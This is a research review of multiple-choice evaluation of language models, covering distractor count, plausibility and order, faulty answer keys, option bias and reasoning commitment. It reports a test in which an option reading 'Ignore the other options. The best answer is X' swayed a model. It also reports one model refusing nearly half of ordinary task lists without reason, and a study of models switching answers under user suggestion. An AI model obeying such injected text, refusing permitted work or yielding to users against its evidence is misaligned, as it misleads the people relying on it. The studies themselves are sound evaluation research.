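According to the abstract, merely including "I don't know" as an option increases wrong picks, but in the detailed results they rose for some models and fell for others. Only four of the 17 models showed the expected shift towards "I don't know". When GPT-5.2 answered directly, its rate of wrong picks fell by 2 percentage points on MedQA and rose by 3 on the journal cases. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the rate rose by 7 points on MedQA and fell by 6 on the journal cases. It answered only 400 questions from each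 set, so a change of 2 or 3 points amounts to about ten answers. It is safer to conclude that models rarely chose "I don't know" and that including it had an inconsistent effect on their other choices.

*CLEAR* provides good evidence about the number of distractors but little about their plausibility. Guo and colleagues relied on exam writers to supply plausible wrong answers and did not measure how close each one was to the correct answer. Number and closeness also rise together in this design, because adding distractors makes the closest one more likely to appear. If a question has three distractors, one chosen at random will be the closest a third of the time, while using all three always includes it.

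### The number of options

Results from outside medicine also show that questions with more options are usually harder. The hardest questions in *SinhalaMMLU* (2025), a test of models in the Sinhala language, had five options. Removing one wrong option at random raised every model's accuracy, though a random guesser would have gained 5 points from the same change. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) compares lists of five and eleven options. The difference was not statistically significant for GPT-4o or the Llama models on arithmetic word problems, but it was significant for every model on another set of reasoning questions.

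A model's training can also make a longer list of options harder, regardless of its content. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained models on questions with between two and ten options and tested them on different numbers. The models were most accurate when the number of options was the same in training and testing, and accuracy fell as the difference grew, probably because the models had overfitted to lists of one length, according to the paper. A drop in accuracy between four options and ten may therefore be partly due to an unfamiliar number of options.

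The clearest measurements come from *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026), which studied "System One" models. These models return probabilities over a fixed list of answers without writing any text, and software agents use them for quick choices, such as which tool to call. The researchers turned two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, into System One models and had them classify messages, either by what a bank's customer wanted or by newsgroup topic. Each question started with the correct label and one wrong label, and the researchers added more wrong labels in a fixed order until the list had 20 labels.

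Average accuracy fell from 95.8% with two options to 73.0% with 20. Corrected for guessing, it still fell from 0.92 to 0.72, so the drop is not only due to the lower chance of guessing correctly. The question, the correct answer and the earlier distractors stayed the same as the list grew, so this is good evidence that adding options causes errors.

Added options seem to do harm mainly when they happen to include a strong competitor. Huang and colleagues also asked the models about each option separately, and converted the odds of "yes" against "no" that it was the correct answer into its share of the total for the whole list. With 20 options, Qwen3-8B's top three together held 99.9% of the total for 83% of the banking questions and 93% of the newsgroup questions, so most distractors received almost no share. But as the list grew from two options to 20, the proportion of questions on which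 no option reached a 90% share rose from 7% to 24% for Qwen3-8B and from 7% to 29% for Gemma 4 12B.

### The closeness of the options

To study closeness, researchers have to change which distractors appear while holding their number constant. Lee and Son (2026) nearly do this in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*. They asked models to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error in a list of otherwise correct ones. They placed the same 30 faulty sentences, one per list, in lists of 4 to 100 sentences, and repeated every test 1,000 times with new distractors in a new order.

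The correct sentences came from either an easy pool of sentences with low difficulty scores or a full pool of sentences at every difficulty level. The table gives accuracy with 4 options and then with 100.

| Model | Easy pool | Full pool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 100.0% → 99.0% | 98.8% → 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5% → 98.1% | 97.3% → 71.7% |
| A.X-4.0 | 97.7% → 95.1% | 89.0% → 56.6% |
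| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 98.9% → 80.0% | 92.6% → 21.2% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 99.8% → 71.4% | 81.2% → 14.0% |

With 100 options, EXAONE-4.0-32B found 71.4% of the errors when the distractors were easy sentences and 14.0% when they came from the full range. Only the distractors differed, so they caused the difference. The number of options mattered far less when the distractors were easy, with the first three models losing less than 3 points between 4 options and 100.

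Prompt length could instead explain the errors, because 100 sentences take up much more space than four. Lee and Son tested this by adding thousands of tokens of irrelevant text. For the Gemini models and A.X-4.0, accuracy at 100 options varied by less than 14 points across types of padding, and Lee and Son consider length a secondary factor. HyperCLOVAX-Think was much more sensitive. Its accuracy varied by 47 points in the easy pool and fell most with English padding.

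The main weakness is the difficulty score, which depends on features such as sentence length, number of clauses and commonly confused constructions. Nobody rated how plausible each sentence was as an answer. The test therefore shows only that harder distractors cause errors in one spelling task. It is reasonable to expect plausible diagnoses to cause errors too, but the test doesn't establish that.

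In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, the CLEAR team (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) later gave seven models ten-option questions in medicine, economics and business. They asked each model every question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4) and ranked the nine distractors by how often that model picked them. They then showed the model the correct answer and three distractors, let it answer, offered one more distractor and asked whether it wanted to switch.

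In one version, the new suggestion was the distractor that the model chose most often, and the first list contained the next three. In another, the suggestion and the list came from the distractors it chose least often, and in a third the researchers picked them at random. Models generally switched most often in the first version. When a model had given the same answer every time, it switched at similar rates in the other two versions. Models tend to choose among only a few of the ten options, so a randomly picked distractor is usually one that the model never chooses.

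The study's design weakens this evidence. The researchers changed the first list and the later suggestion together, so we can't tell which one caused the extra switching. Also, if a model's usual answer to the ten-option question was wrong, that answer was by definition its most popular distractor, so the first version left it off the initial list and then offered it as the suggestion. A model that switched was then returning to its original answer, but Guo and colleagues would still count this as giving way to the user. The test also measures switching, not accuracy.

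With random distractors, models switched answers on the economics questions 10.1% of the time on average when all their earlier answers had agreed, and 37.6% of the time when those answers had varied. On the diagnosis questions, the rates were 29.0% and 39.6%. A new option is more likely to change the answer if the model was already uncertain. This is a correlation, since the questions that produced varied answers may differ in other ways.

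In *ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026), models read a short story in Arabic, Amharic or Japanese and chose the proverb that fit it. Every question included three kinds of distractor, so they can be compared with the question and the number of options held constant. One distractor shared the correct proverb's theme. Another came from a different theme but was the closest match in meaning, as measured by a language-processing program. The third was chosen at random from a different theme.

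One Japanese question asks which proverb fits a teacher who checks exam papers twice before handing them out. The correct answer is "Tap the stone bridge before crossing." Seven models got it wrong, and four of them chose the near match, "Experience is worth more than a tortoise's shell."

Across all the Arabic questions, near matches accounted for 34.4% of the errors, proverbs on the same theme for 31.2%, and random proverbs for 26.9%. The paper doesn't account for the remaining 7.5%. The gap between near matches and random proverbs was 16.2 points for Gemma 3 27B, the best model in Arabic, and close to zero for the smallest model, which was guessing. In Amharic, where even the best model scored only 41.3%, the three kinds accounted for almost equal shares of the errors. Apparently, a model has to understand a question fairly well before it picks close distractors more often than others.

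Haj Ahmed and Grissom also report that models tend to choose the same wrong option. On average, the most popular wrong proverb received 65% of the wrong answers in Arabic, 62% in Japanese and 53% in Amharic, compared with 33% if the answers were spread evenly. This baseline is too low, because a few random guesses rarely spread evenly. If ten models guessed independently among three wrong options, the most popular option would get 49% of their choices on average. The average would be 54% with six models and 59% with four.

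Based on the reported accuracies, about ten of the 14 models missed a typical Amharic question, about six an Arabic one and about four a Japanese one. Chance would therefore produce most of the apparent agreement, and only the Arabic result is well above chance. Some real agreement would not be surprising, because models may treat similar wrong answers as plausible. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) asked several models to write distractors and found that they resembled one another's but not those written by people.

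Distractors that exam writers choose to mislead students may not mislead a model. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared models' option probabilities with the answers of human test-takers. Large models were good at predicting the correct answer but bad at predicting which wrong options people would choose. In one example, a small Qwen model assigned almost no probability to a distractor that many people chose.

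Human judgment was more useful in *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past. For some questions, a person marked the strongest distractors in advance as "partially valid". Models gave these a higher probability than the correct answer about two-thirds of the time. The two findings are compatible, because the distractors in *Chronologic* were nearly right, whereas exam distractors are often based on mistakes typical of students. Language models also wrote most of the strong distractors in *Chronologic*, which may have made other models more likely to choose them. Some nearly right answers may also be defensible, in which case the fault lies with the question.

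Researchers also use "distractor" for misleading material elsewhere in the prompt. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added either random documents or misleading text written for the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with the random documents and to 48.0 with the misleading text. Distractors closer to the task lowered the score more here too, but this result does not show how a model chooses from a list of answers.

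### The order of the options

Order is the easiest of the three factors to test, because researchers can shuffle a list without changing its content. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, shuffling changed 4.1% of answers when questions had two options and 14.4% when they had 20. Shuffling also changed the answers of newer commercial models. Across five sets of questions, it changed 13.2% of GPT-6 Luna's answers on average, and 27.7% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult ten-option exam questions. GPT-6 Luna gives identical answers to identical requests, so the new order must have caused the changes.

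In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues tested the strong and weak options separately. Shuffling only Qwen3-8B's three strongest options in a list of 20 changed 14.0% of its answers. Shuffling only the other 17, while the top three kept their positions and letters, changed 15.3%, even though the model had given those 17 almost no probability when it judged them one at a time. The simple softmax example can't produce this result, because there a weak option affects the others only by taking a share of the total probability. In a real model, the weak options also affect the scores of the strong ones.

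Still, order explains only a small part of the errors that came with longer lists. Without correction, the models lost nearly 23 points of accuracy between two options and 20. One way to cancel the effect of order is to rotate the list so that every option takes every position, then average the results. With 20 options, this raised average accuracy only from 73.0% to 74.5%. A more thorough method, which discards the weak options and then rotates the few that remain, removed the dependence on order completely and reached 73.8%. Order mattered more on harder questions, such as those in MMLU-Pro, where rotation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 47.6% to 53.1%.

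Difficult distractors can also make a model rely more on position. In Lee and Son's spelling test, the faulty sentence was equally likely to appear anywhere in the list, so about 10% of a model's answers should fall in the first 10 of the 100 places. With the easy pool, HyperCLOVAX-Think exceeded this by 9 percentage points and EXAONE-4.0-32B by 2. With the full pool, they exceeded it by 53 and 31 points respectively. The number of options was the same, so the harder distractors must have caused the shift towards the top of the list. The Gemini models showed almost no such shift, even when their accuracy fell. The test accepted only a sentence number, so no model could abstain, and a guess near the top of the list was therefore a poor way of choosing rather than forced commitment.

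Huang and colleagues' results include a clear case of false certainty. They grouped the 20-option questions by how sure the model was when it judged each option alone. When Gemma 4 12B's top option in these separate judgments held less than 0.6 of the total across all options, shuffling the list changed 26% of its answers. Yet when it saw the whole list, it gave its chosen answer an average probability of 0.95. That high probability did not reflect the uncertainty shown by the separate judgments and the effect of shuffling.

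Judging each option separately can also show that a model rejects all of them, which the probabilities for a list cannot show. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 2% for one option and 1% for another, it has rejected both. Rescaling the odds to sum to one, as Huang and colleagues did, would turn these figures into 0.67 and 0.33 and make the first option look like a reasonable answer. This did no harm in their experiment, where every list contained the correct label, but in an answer-removed test it would discard the evidence that the model should abstain.

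## When is the question at fault?

Some apparent model errors are faults in the question. The answer key may be wrong, a distractor may be as defensible as the keyed answer, or the instructions may require one choice when several options are correct. These faults distort accuracy scores. They also affect how we should judge a model's uncertainty, because a model is right to divide its probability between two defensible options.

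### Wrong keys and second correct answers

Questions that ask for the "best" answer cause many of the disputes. In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026), they made up much of what models missed, and distractors very similar to the key were another major cause of errors. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) gives a clear example from exams on Scrum, a method of managing software projects, in which two statements in the official guide point to different answers. The key follows the general rule, but the models followed the more specific statement and were marked wrong.

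Attempts to make tests harder can add distractors that are actually correct. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with extra distractors written by language models. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check both tests against 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions. The detected rate of correct distractors rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. In one MMLU-Pro question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the key is "zero" and an added distractor is "does not change". The 22% is a rough estimate because the models agreed only moderately with human annotators.

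In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), an auditor disputed the answer key for 93 of 827 MMLU-Pro questions (11.2%). Among the questions used in the paper's experiments, the auditor accepted the key for 94% of those classed as known to the model but only 79% of those classed as borderline. Questions on which a model wavers therefore seem more likely to be faulty. Faulty questions may also explain some of the many MMLU-Pro answers that GPT-6 Luna changed when the options were reordered, since the model may have switched harmlessly between two correct options.

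Some questions in the original MMLU have no correct option. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports cases where someone cut the list from five options to four and dropped the correct one. These questions are like tests that remove the correct answer on purpose, except that the scoring still counts one of the wrong answers as correct.

### When people disagree with the key

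*Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Balepur et al., 2024) was an early attempt to measure the problem. The study used 125 questions from Social IQa, which has three options per question, and 125 from CommonsenseQA, which has five. Five people rated each option from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), for 5,000 ratings in all. Nobody rated two options from the same question, so each option was rated independently of the others.

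In both tests, the answer marked correct was not the top-rated option on 22.4% of the questions. One of these questions asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and making up for the failure. Ash could easily feel "accomplished" (average rating 3.6), "relieved" (4.2) and "proud" (4.8), but only "accomplished" is marked correct.

The table shows how often models and people chose the key when they saw the full list. In "disputed" questions, an option other than the key had the highest rating.

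| | Social IQa, disputed | Social IQa, other | CommonsenseQA, disputed | CommonsenseQA, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 53.8% | 84.1% | 63.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4 | 53.8% | 89.9% | 59.3% | 92.0% |
| People | 71.2% | 94.4% | 70.4% | 92.6% |

Models did much worse on the disputed questions. GPT-4 scored no better than the average model on them, although it was well ahead on the rest. We would expect this if the questions were at fault, because greater ability doesn't help a model guess which of several defensible answers the test's makers preferred. The average model's score fell more than people's did on Social IQa, but on CommonsenseQA it fell by about 19 points and people's fell by 22, although Palta and colleagues report a larger drop for models. Each disputed set has fewer than 30 questions, so a single answer changes a model's score by nearly 4 points.

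People who saw the full list still chose the key on about 70% of the disputed questions, and with five ratings per option, some disputes could be due to chance. The 22.4% is therefore not a rate of wrong keys. But when the researchers inspected the disputed questions by hand, they found a prominent problem in nearly all of them, most often ambiguity or options that didn't fit the question. The great majority of undisputed questions in a comparison sample had no prominent problem.

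### When several options are correct

Requiring a single choice is itself a fault when several options are correct. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested how three "decision models" divide probability in this situation: Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. They are the same kind of model as the System One models in the experiments on adding options.

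The instructions were to choose every correct option, but the probabilities must sum to one, so raising the probability of one correct option leaves less for the others. If two options out of ten are correct, an even split would give each 0.5. The models instead put most of the probability on one. For example, one question is which tennis player is older, Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin. The two correct options are passages that each give one player's date of birth, and both are needed to answer. Jev gave Rubin's passage 0.93 and Sharapova's 0.07.

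Munot used three sets of questions, in which models had to choose software tools for a task, passages that support an answer, or articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that a state had violated. When several options were correct, the highest and lowest probabilities for correct options differed by an average of 55 to 74 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. The models often ranked every correct option above every distractor, but in 28–50% of those cases, at least one correct option still received less than an even share of the total probability.

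Differences in relevance can't explain all of this. When Munot listed five identical copies of a correct option, the probabilities of the highest and lowest copies still differed by an average of 17 to 79 points. d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions chose the first copy in 76–98% of their answers. A high option probability is therefore poor evidence that the other options are wrong.

In another test, Munot deleted the correct option that had the highest probability. The average probability of the next correct option rose from 0.11–0.19 to 0.53–0.71. But the models were about as confident when no option on the list was correct: their average confidence in the chosen option was 0.49–0.71 for the supporting passages and 0.74–0.87 for the tools and the legal articles. The rise therefore isn't good evidence that the models recognized a second right answer.

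Adding "none of the above" helped when the wrong options were easy to reject. When those options came at random from other questions, the models chose "none of the above" in 93–100% of the lists they answered. They chose it in 79–88% of lists of a question's own irrelevant passages. On legal cases with no violation, Jev chose it 37% of the time, GPT-6 Luna Decisions 17% and d1 7%. Every case reached the court because someone alleged a violation, so some of the listed articles may well have looked applicable. GPT-6 Luna Decisions also refused nearly half of the lists with random options and gave no reason, so its results there are incomplete.

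Asking about each option separately stops the options from competing, but it didn't solve the problem. In eight of nine comparisons, models identified the exact set of correct options less often with separate yes-or-no questions than with the list, even though Munot used the best possible cut-off for accepting an option. The study leaves out models that answer in text. Its correct options also mostly belong together, like two tools for one job, whereas two defensible diagnoses compete with each other.

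*Chronologic*, the test of how well models represent the past, gives partial credit for rival answers. Models often assigned its "partially valid" distractors a higher probability than the correct answer. When models wrote their own answers, a judging model preferred the distractor to the model's answer 69% of the time. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the judge's instructions may have been lenient towards the kinds of error these distractors contain.

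One question asks what a US Army engineer would have written in 1861 about large smooth-bore guns. Two passages from the period count as correct, and the judge's comparisons gave them strengths of 4.33 and 1.40. A distractor written by Claude Opus 5 received 1.34, almost the same as the second passage. An ordinary exam would give the distractor no credit, although an expert had marked it as partly valid. However, graded scores depend on judgments that are open to dispute. When pairs of human readers compared the same two answers, they agreed on the better one only two-thirds of the time.

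### Finding faulty questions from probabilities

Experts can't check every question in a large test, so researchers look for signs of faulty questions in models' answers. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) measured how three small open models divided probability among the options in four tests. The spread of probability over the options a model rejected was useful for comparing whole tests but not for judging single questions, because different models produced almost unrelated results for the same question.

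In another test, every distractor was replaced with the name of a city. The correct answer should then be obvious, so a model that still misses it may be reacting to a fault in the question. Accuracy rose to between 98.5% and 99.7%, from as low as 60.2% on MMLU. Of the 30 remaining failures, 21 were caused by the method. In 15 of those, the question asked which option did not fit a description, so a city name was a valid answer. The other nine pointed to possible faults in the questions, including three wrong answer keys and three ambiguous passages.

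Song and Park compared their results with expert reviews of 373 MMLU questions, nine of which had faults. The city-name test flagged two questions, both faulty, but missed the other seven. One reason may be that it replaces distractors that could be defensible. If asthma is a fair answer to the cough item, swapping it for "Lisbon" hides the problem. A model could also find the answer without reading the question, because it is the only option that isn't a city.

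Truong and colleagues looked for faulty questions using patterns in models' right and wrong answers. On a sound question, models that do well on the rest of the test should usually do better than models that do badly. The researchers flagged the 50 questions in each of nine tests that fitted this pattern worst, and reviewers confirmed faults in up to 84% of them. Because these were the most suspicious questions, the figure does not estimate the share of faulty questions overall.

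Some of the confirmed faults were in MedQA, which several of the abstention studies used. Two licensed medical professionals found questions that left out necessary clinical details, and others whose options were so similar that experts would have to debate best practice. Some answers marked wrong in those studies may therefore have been defensible, but faulty questions can't explain why the same models abstained more when the prompt stressed safety.

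### Is the format itself flawed?

Balepur and colleagues (2025) argue that better questions would not be enough because the goal of picking the best answer is too rigid. A single answer key is a poor fit for subjective matters such as morals, culture and much of common sense. Choosing from a list also tests whether a model can recognize a good answer, not whether it can produce one. *Chronologic* supports the second point. When reasoning models saw one of their own poor answers beside a correct one, they rejected their own answer 71–84% of the time.

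Balepur and colleagues propose keeping multiple choice for objective facts and comprehension, and adding versions in which models answer without options or justify their choice. A model could earn partial credit by justifying a defensible option that differs from the answer key. For ordinary multiple-choice questions, they recommend question-writing rules borrowed from education, and scoring methods that let a model assign probabilities to the options or abstain. They also defend multiple choice against free-text tests, which are harder to run in every subject and depend on subjective grading.

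People and software do pose closed lists, which justifies testing models on them despite the critique. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that this happens in tasks such as ranking search results or judging other models' answers. They estimate that ChatGPT users rarely ask for such judgments, but the estimate comes from conversations collected by 2023 and leaves out choices that software requests automatically. Companies now sell decision models to make those choices. However, a real list of tools or diagnoses may contain several good options or none, so the use of such lists doesn't justify the rule that a model must always pick exactly one.

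### Telling a bad question from a bad answer

One way to find faulty questions is to start with those that almost every model misses. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed every question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found wrong answer keys for two of the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school statistics exam. It also helps to check whether the wrong answers cluster on one option. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (Diener, Frick and Kriek, 2026) treats such a cluster as a sign that students share a misconception. A wrong key or a second correct answer would produce the same cluster, so experts have to determine the cause.

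The experts should answer independently, without seeing the key, and say whether they could defend any other option. If half of a group of doctors choose asthma for the cough item, the question is at fault, and asthma should not count as an error. But a fault in the question doesn't excuse false certainty about either answer.

If the experts agree on the key, the next step is to ask the model the same question without options. A model that writes "post-infectious cough" but picks asthma from the list has probably learned the right answer and made the error because of the list. If it answers "asthma" both times, it has more likely learned something false. A wrong answer without options is weaker evidence than a right one, because producing an answer can be harder than recognizing it. This step doesn't work for questions such as "Which of these is best?", which make no sense without the list.

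The last step is to replace asthma, the distractor that the model chose, with a real diagnosis that the facts rule out. Pneumonia would work, since the chest X-ray is normal. The model should answer both versions with the options in several orders. If it picks the key once asthma is gone, asthma was the option that misled it. If it still misses, the cause is probably a gap in its knowledge or a misreading of the facts. A useful variation is to keep asthma as an option and add to the question that the patient doesn't wheeze, doesn't cough more at night and has normal results on asthma tests. Asthma is then much harder to defend, and if the model still chooses it, the model is at fault rather than the question.

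## How does a doubtful model arrive at one option?

A doubtful model reads the options, compares them, often reasons in text, and then emits a single letter. It can lose some of its doubt at each step. The loss at the last step follows from arithmetic. Evidence about the earlier steps is thinner, and much of it comes from small open models or from questions that weren't multiple choice.

In the cough item, the list confines the model to four diagnoses that someone else chose, so the model may stop considering other causes even as it reads. When it compares the four, the softmax shows that post-infectious cough has more support than asthma, but not whether either has much. If the model then reasons in text, it predicts each new sentence partly from those it has already written. A sentence such as "the recent cold points to a post-infectious cough" makes A more probable, and a probability that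 began at 0.38 could rise to 0.95 before the model writes its answer. With random sampling turned off, the model then writes the most probable letter. It writes "A" whether the probabilities of A and B are 0.38 and 0.33 or 0.96 and 0.02. The option probabilities can reveal doubt that is lost at this last step, but not doubt that the reasoning has already removed.

### Choosing the least incorrect option

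In 2024, *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* examined how models compare options. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly regardless of the order of the options. They then turned each option into a separate true-or-false question. A model that picks A because it considers B, C and D false should accept A and reject the other three.

The models usually accepted the correct option, but they also accepted many wrong ones. The table shows results for MMLU and a set of medical entrance-exam questions, with no worked examples in the prompt.

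| Model | Accepted the correct option, MMLU | Rejected wrong options, MMLU | Accepted the correct option, medical | Rejected wrong options, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 73.0% | 88.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6% | 65.9% | 89.0% | 72.4% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 97.2% | 41.7% | 92.3% | 42.3% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 93.3% | 43.7% | 92.4% | 52.7% |

LLaMA 3 70B accepted more than half of the wrong options, even though it had never chosen one of them from the list. This fits the paper's "least incorrect" explanation, since the model seems to treat several options as partly correct, but a tendency to answer "yes" would produce much the same figures. Under either explanation, a correct pick from a list doesn't show that the model has ruled out the alternatives. On a best-answer question such as the cough item, accepting asthma as a possible cause wouldn't be a mistake.

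The researchers also repeated questions that the models had got wrong, this time asking the models to select every option they considered correct. The selections included the correct answer 79–94% of the time, which suggests that the models had often treated it as plausible. However, a model that selected every option would score 100% on this measure.

Another test replaced the wrong option that a model had picked with meaningless characters. The models then chose the correct answer in 31–58% of cases. Guessing among the three remaining options would give 33%, so the models at the bottom of that range probably didn't know the answer, rather than knowing it and being drawn to the wrong option. All the models in this study are now old.

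### Answering from the options

Models also favour some options before they take the question into account. *Choices Speak Louder Than Questions* (Cho, So and Lee, 2025) measured this by blanking out the question and comparing the option probabilities with and without it. The table applies this method to the cough item, again with invented figures. "Options alone" means the model sees the four diagnoses but not the question.

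| Option | Options alone | With the question | Normalized probability shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Post-infectious cough | 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.06 |
| B. Asthma | 0.36 | 0.33 | −0.09 |
| C. Postnasal drip | 0.16 | 0.21 | +0.15 |
| D. Acid reflux | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

With the question included, the model gives A 1.15 times the probability of B. With only the options, the ratio is already 1.11, so most of A's lead doesn't depend on this patient. Cho and colleagues call a pick "choice sensitive" when the options alone contribute more to the winner's lead over the runner-up than the question does. On a logarithmic scale, A's lead is 0.14, with 0.11 from the options and 0.04 from the question (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

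The last column gives the score that Cho and colleagues propose in place of raw probability:

normalized probability shift = [log P(option, given question and options) − log P(option, given options alone)] ÷ [−log P(option, given options alone)]

The score is zero if the question doesn't change an option's probability and one if the question makes the option certain. Dividing by the last term lets us fairly compare options that start from different probabilities.

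Cho and colleagues tested open models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. When the prompt listed the options, 20–40% of picks were choice sensitive. The rate was 50–60% in a fill-in format, where the model never sees the list and a program scores the probability of each option's text as a continuation. Larger Qwen models were less choice sensitive in the fill-in format, but not consistently when the options were listed.

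A preference that comes from the options can still be informative. When Llama 3.1 8B answered MMLU questions with a letter, about 24% of its picks were choice sensitive, and about 60% of those were correct, compared with 70% of the rest. In the cough example, the normalized shift favours postnasal drip because the history raises its probability the most. But a doctor who knew that post-infectious coughs are common would also lean towards A before hearing about the patient, and would be right to take that into account. The score therefore measures how much the question affects the model's answer, and can rank the options badly.

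Other preferences can't be justified in this way. Cho and colleagues replaced one distractor with the text "Ignore the other options. The best answer is X", where X was an answer letter. Llama 3.1 8B chose this option on 27.5% of MMLU questions under ordinary scoring and on 10.1% under the normalized shift.

*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that some large models exceed 50% accuracy on medical exams with the questions hidden. Random guessing among four options would give 25%. This complicates the same team's MedQAbstain result, in which models rarely abstained when they saw only the options. A model that can find half the answers from the options alone has some basis for a guess. But it still has no information about the patient, and its option probabilities don't show how much of its preference comes from the list of options.

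### When does the model settle on an answer?

A model that has already settled on an answer may write reasoning that only justifies it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) studied this using a single question with two alternatives but no lettered options. The user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recommended walking in 194 of 210 attempts and driving in 10. Even when it reasoned at length first, it recommended walking in 85–100% of the sampled attempts, depending on the system prompt.

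Jo then looked for the answer inside the model before it appeared in the text, using an "activation oracle", a second language model trained to answer questions about the first one's internal activity. In 22 of the attempts, Jo asked the oracle just before the recommendation whether the model was going to say walk or drive. The oracle answered "walk" in 15 cases (68%), compared with 17% on unrelated prompts. Five of those 15 came from the six attempts that ended in "drive", so the model may have favoured walking at first and switched late.

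These results are preliminary. In a check that used activity from the answer itself, the oracle was right in 11 of 16 cases when its question named the two alternatives, but in only 2 of 16 when it was asked what answer the model would give. The "walk" readings did not become significantly more common closer to the answer, so they don't show when the model settled on one. The oracle may also have responded to the short distance in the model's question rather than to a decision. Above all, a model that answers "walk" 92% of the time shows little doubt. The experiment shows how reasoning can fail to correct an answer, but by the definitions used here it is mostly a case of confident error.

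Other researchers have stronger evidence that a model can lean toward an answer before it reasons. According to Jo's summary, Cox and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers that predicted a model's final answer well on most tasks, using its internal activity just before it began to reason. The researchers changed the answer in more than half of cases by altering that activity. An early leaning can therefore influence the answer as well as predict it.

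In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) used only token probabilities to measure a model's uncertainty over the first 128 tokens of its reasoning, then the first 256, and so on up to 2,048. One measure was the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens at each position. A simple classifier then used these measures to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. If an early part of the reasoning predicted errors better than the whole, Thoria and colleagues called the failures "committed" and the most predictive length the "commitment point". If the whole text predicted errors best, they called the pattern "persistent uncertainty".

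One study found committed failure in 14 of 23 combinations of model and question set, and persistent uncertainty in the other nine. Most of the sets contained mathematics or programming problems. The only multiple-choice set in the count was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. Of the six models tested on it, three showed persistent uncertainty and three showed a weak form of commitment, in which the advantage of the early text was within the margin of error.

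The count makes the evidence for a commitment point look stronger than it is. In the committed group, the early text improved prediction by an average of only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. All 14 combinations in the group showed an improvement because inclusion required one. Choosing the best of several lengths also makes an improvement more likely to appear by chance. Even a clear improvement might occur because difficult questions produce uncertain text from the start, without the model having stopped considering alternatives.

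### Does hesitation in the reasoning predict errors?

Hesitation in a single piece of reasoning modestly predicts whether the answer is right. Thoria and colleagues compared the token measures from one attempt with agreement among 15 attempts, using three models on GPQA Diamond. The token measures scored about 0.42 at detecting wrong answers and agreement scored about 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Combining them raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045, which was within the margin of error for each model.

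Token uncertainty is also different from hedging in words. A model can write "perhaps" with a probability close to one, or split its probability between two numbers without expressing any doubt. In *AbstentionBench*, models also expressed doubt about questions they were right to answer, so a "wait" or a "perhaps" on its own is weak evidence of an error. Doubt matters more if the model names a specific gap, such as a missing body weight, and then answers without filling it.

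Working through a problem doesn't always improve a model's estimate of its own accuracy. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they solved open-ended problems. Their confidence was usually better calibrated afterward, but Claude's was worse calibrated on logic puzzles.

### Wrong answers when the right one was probable

A model can also give a wrong answer while assigning substantial probability to the right one. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, studied this mainly with short-answer trivia questions, using Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each wrong answer, they added up the probabilities of the first tokens that could begin the right one. In models trained to follow instructions, the total was at least 0.2 for 16–47% of wrong answers, and this share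 rose with model size.

In one example, the right answer is "Saint Basil's Cathedral". The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.24, "C" 0.13 and "St" 0.12, and each of these could begin an accepted name. Together they had about half of the probability, but the model chose "Mos" because it was the most probable single token, at 0.31. A lettered question avoids this problem because each option has only one letter.

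Most of these cases don't show that the model knew the right answer, although the paper's subtitle says larger models misfire "despite knowing the answer". In roughly 80% of them, the model's first token matched the right answer but the rest did not, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" for "Adam Smith". The probability it assigned to "Adam" may have reflected Levine rather than Smith. Only 3–10% of all the model's wrong answers were cases where it gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.2 and then began a different one.

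Those remaining cases are more relevant to multiple choice because two answers compete. The average probability of the wrong first token rose with model size in the instruction-trained models, from 0.31 to 0.57 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama. It stayed near 0.3 in the base models, which suggests instruction training makes large models more decisive even when they are wrong.

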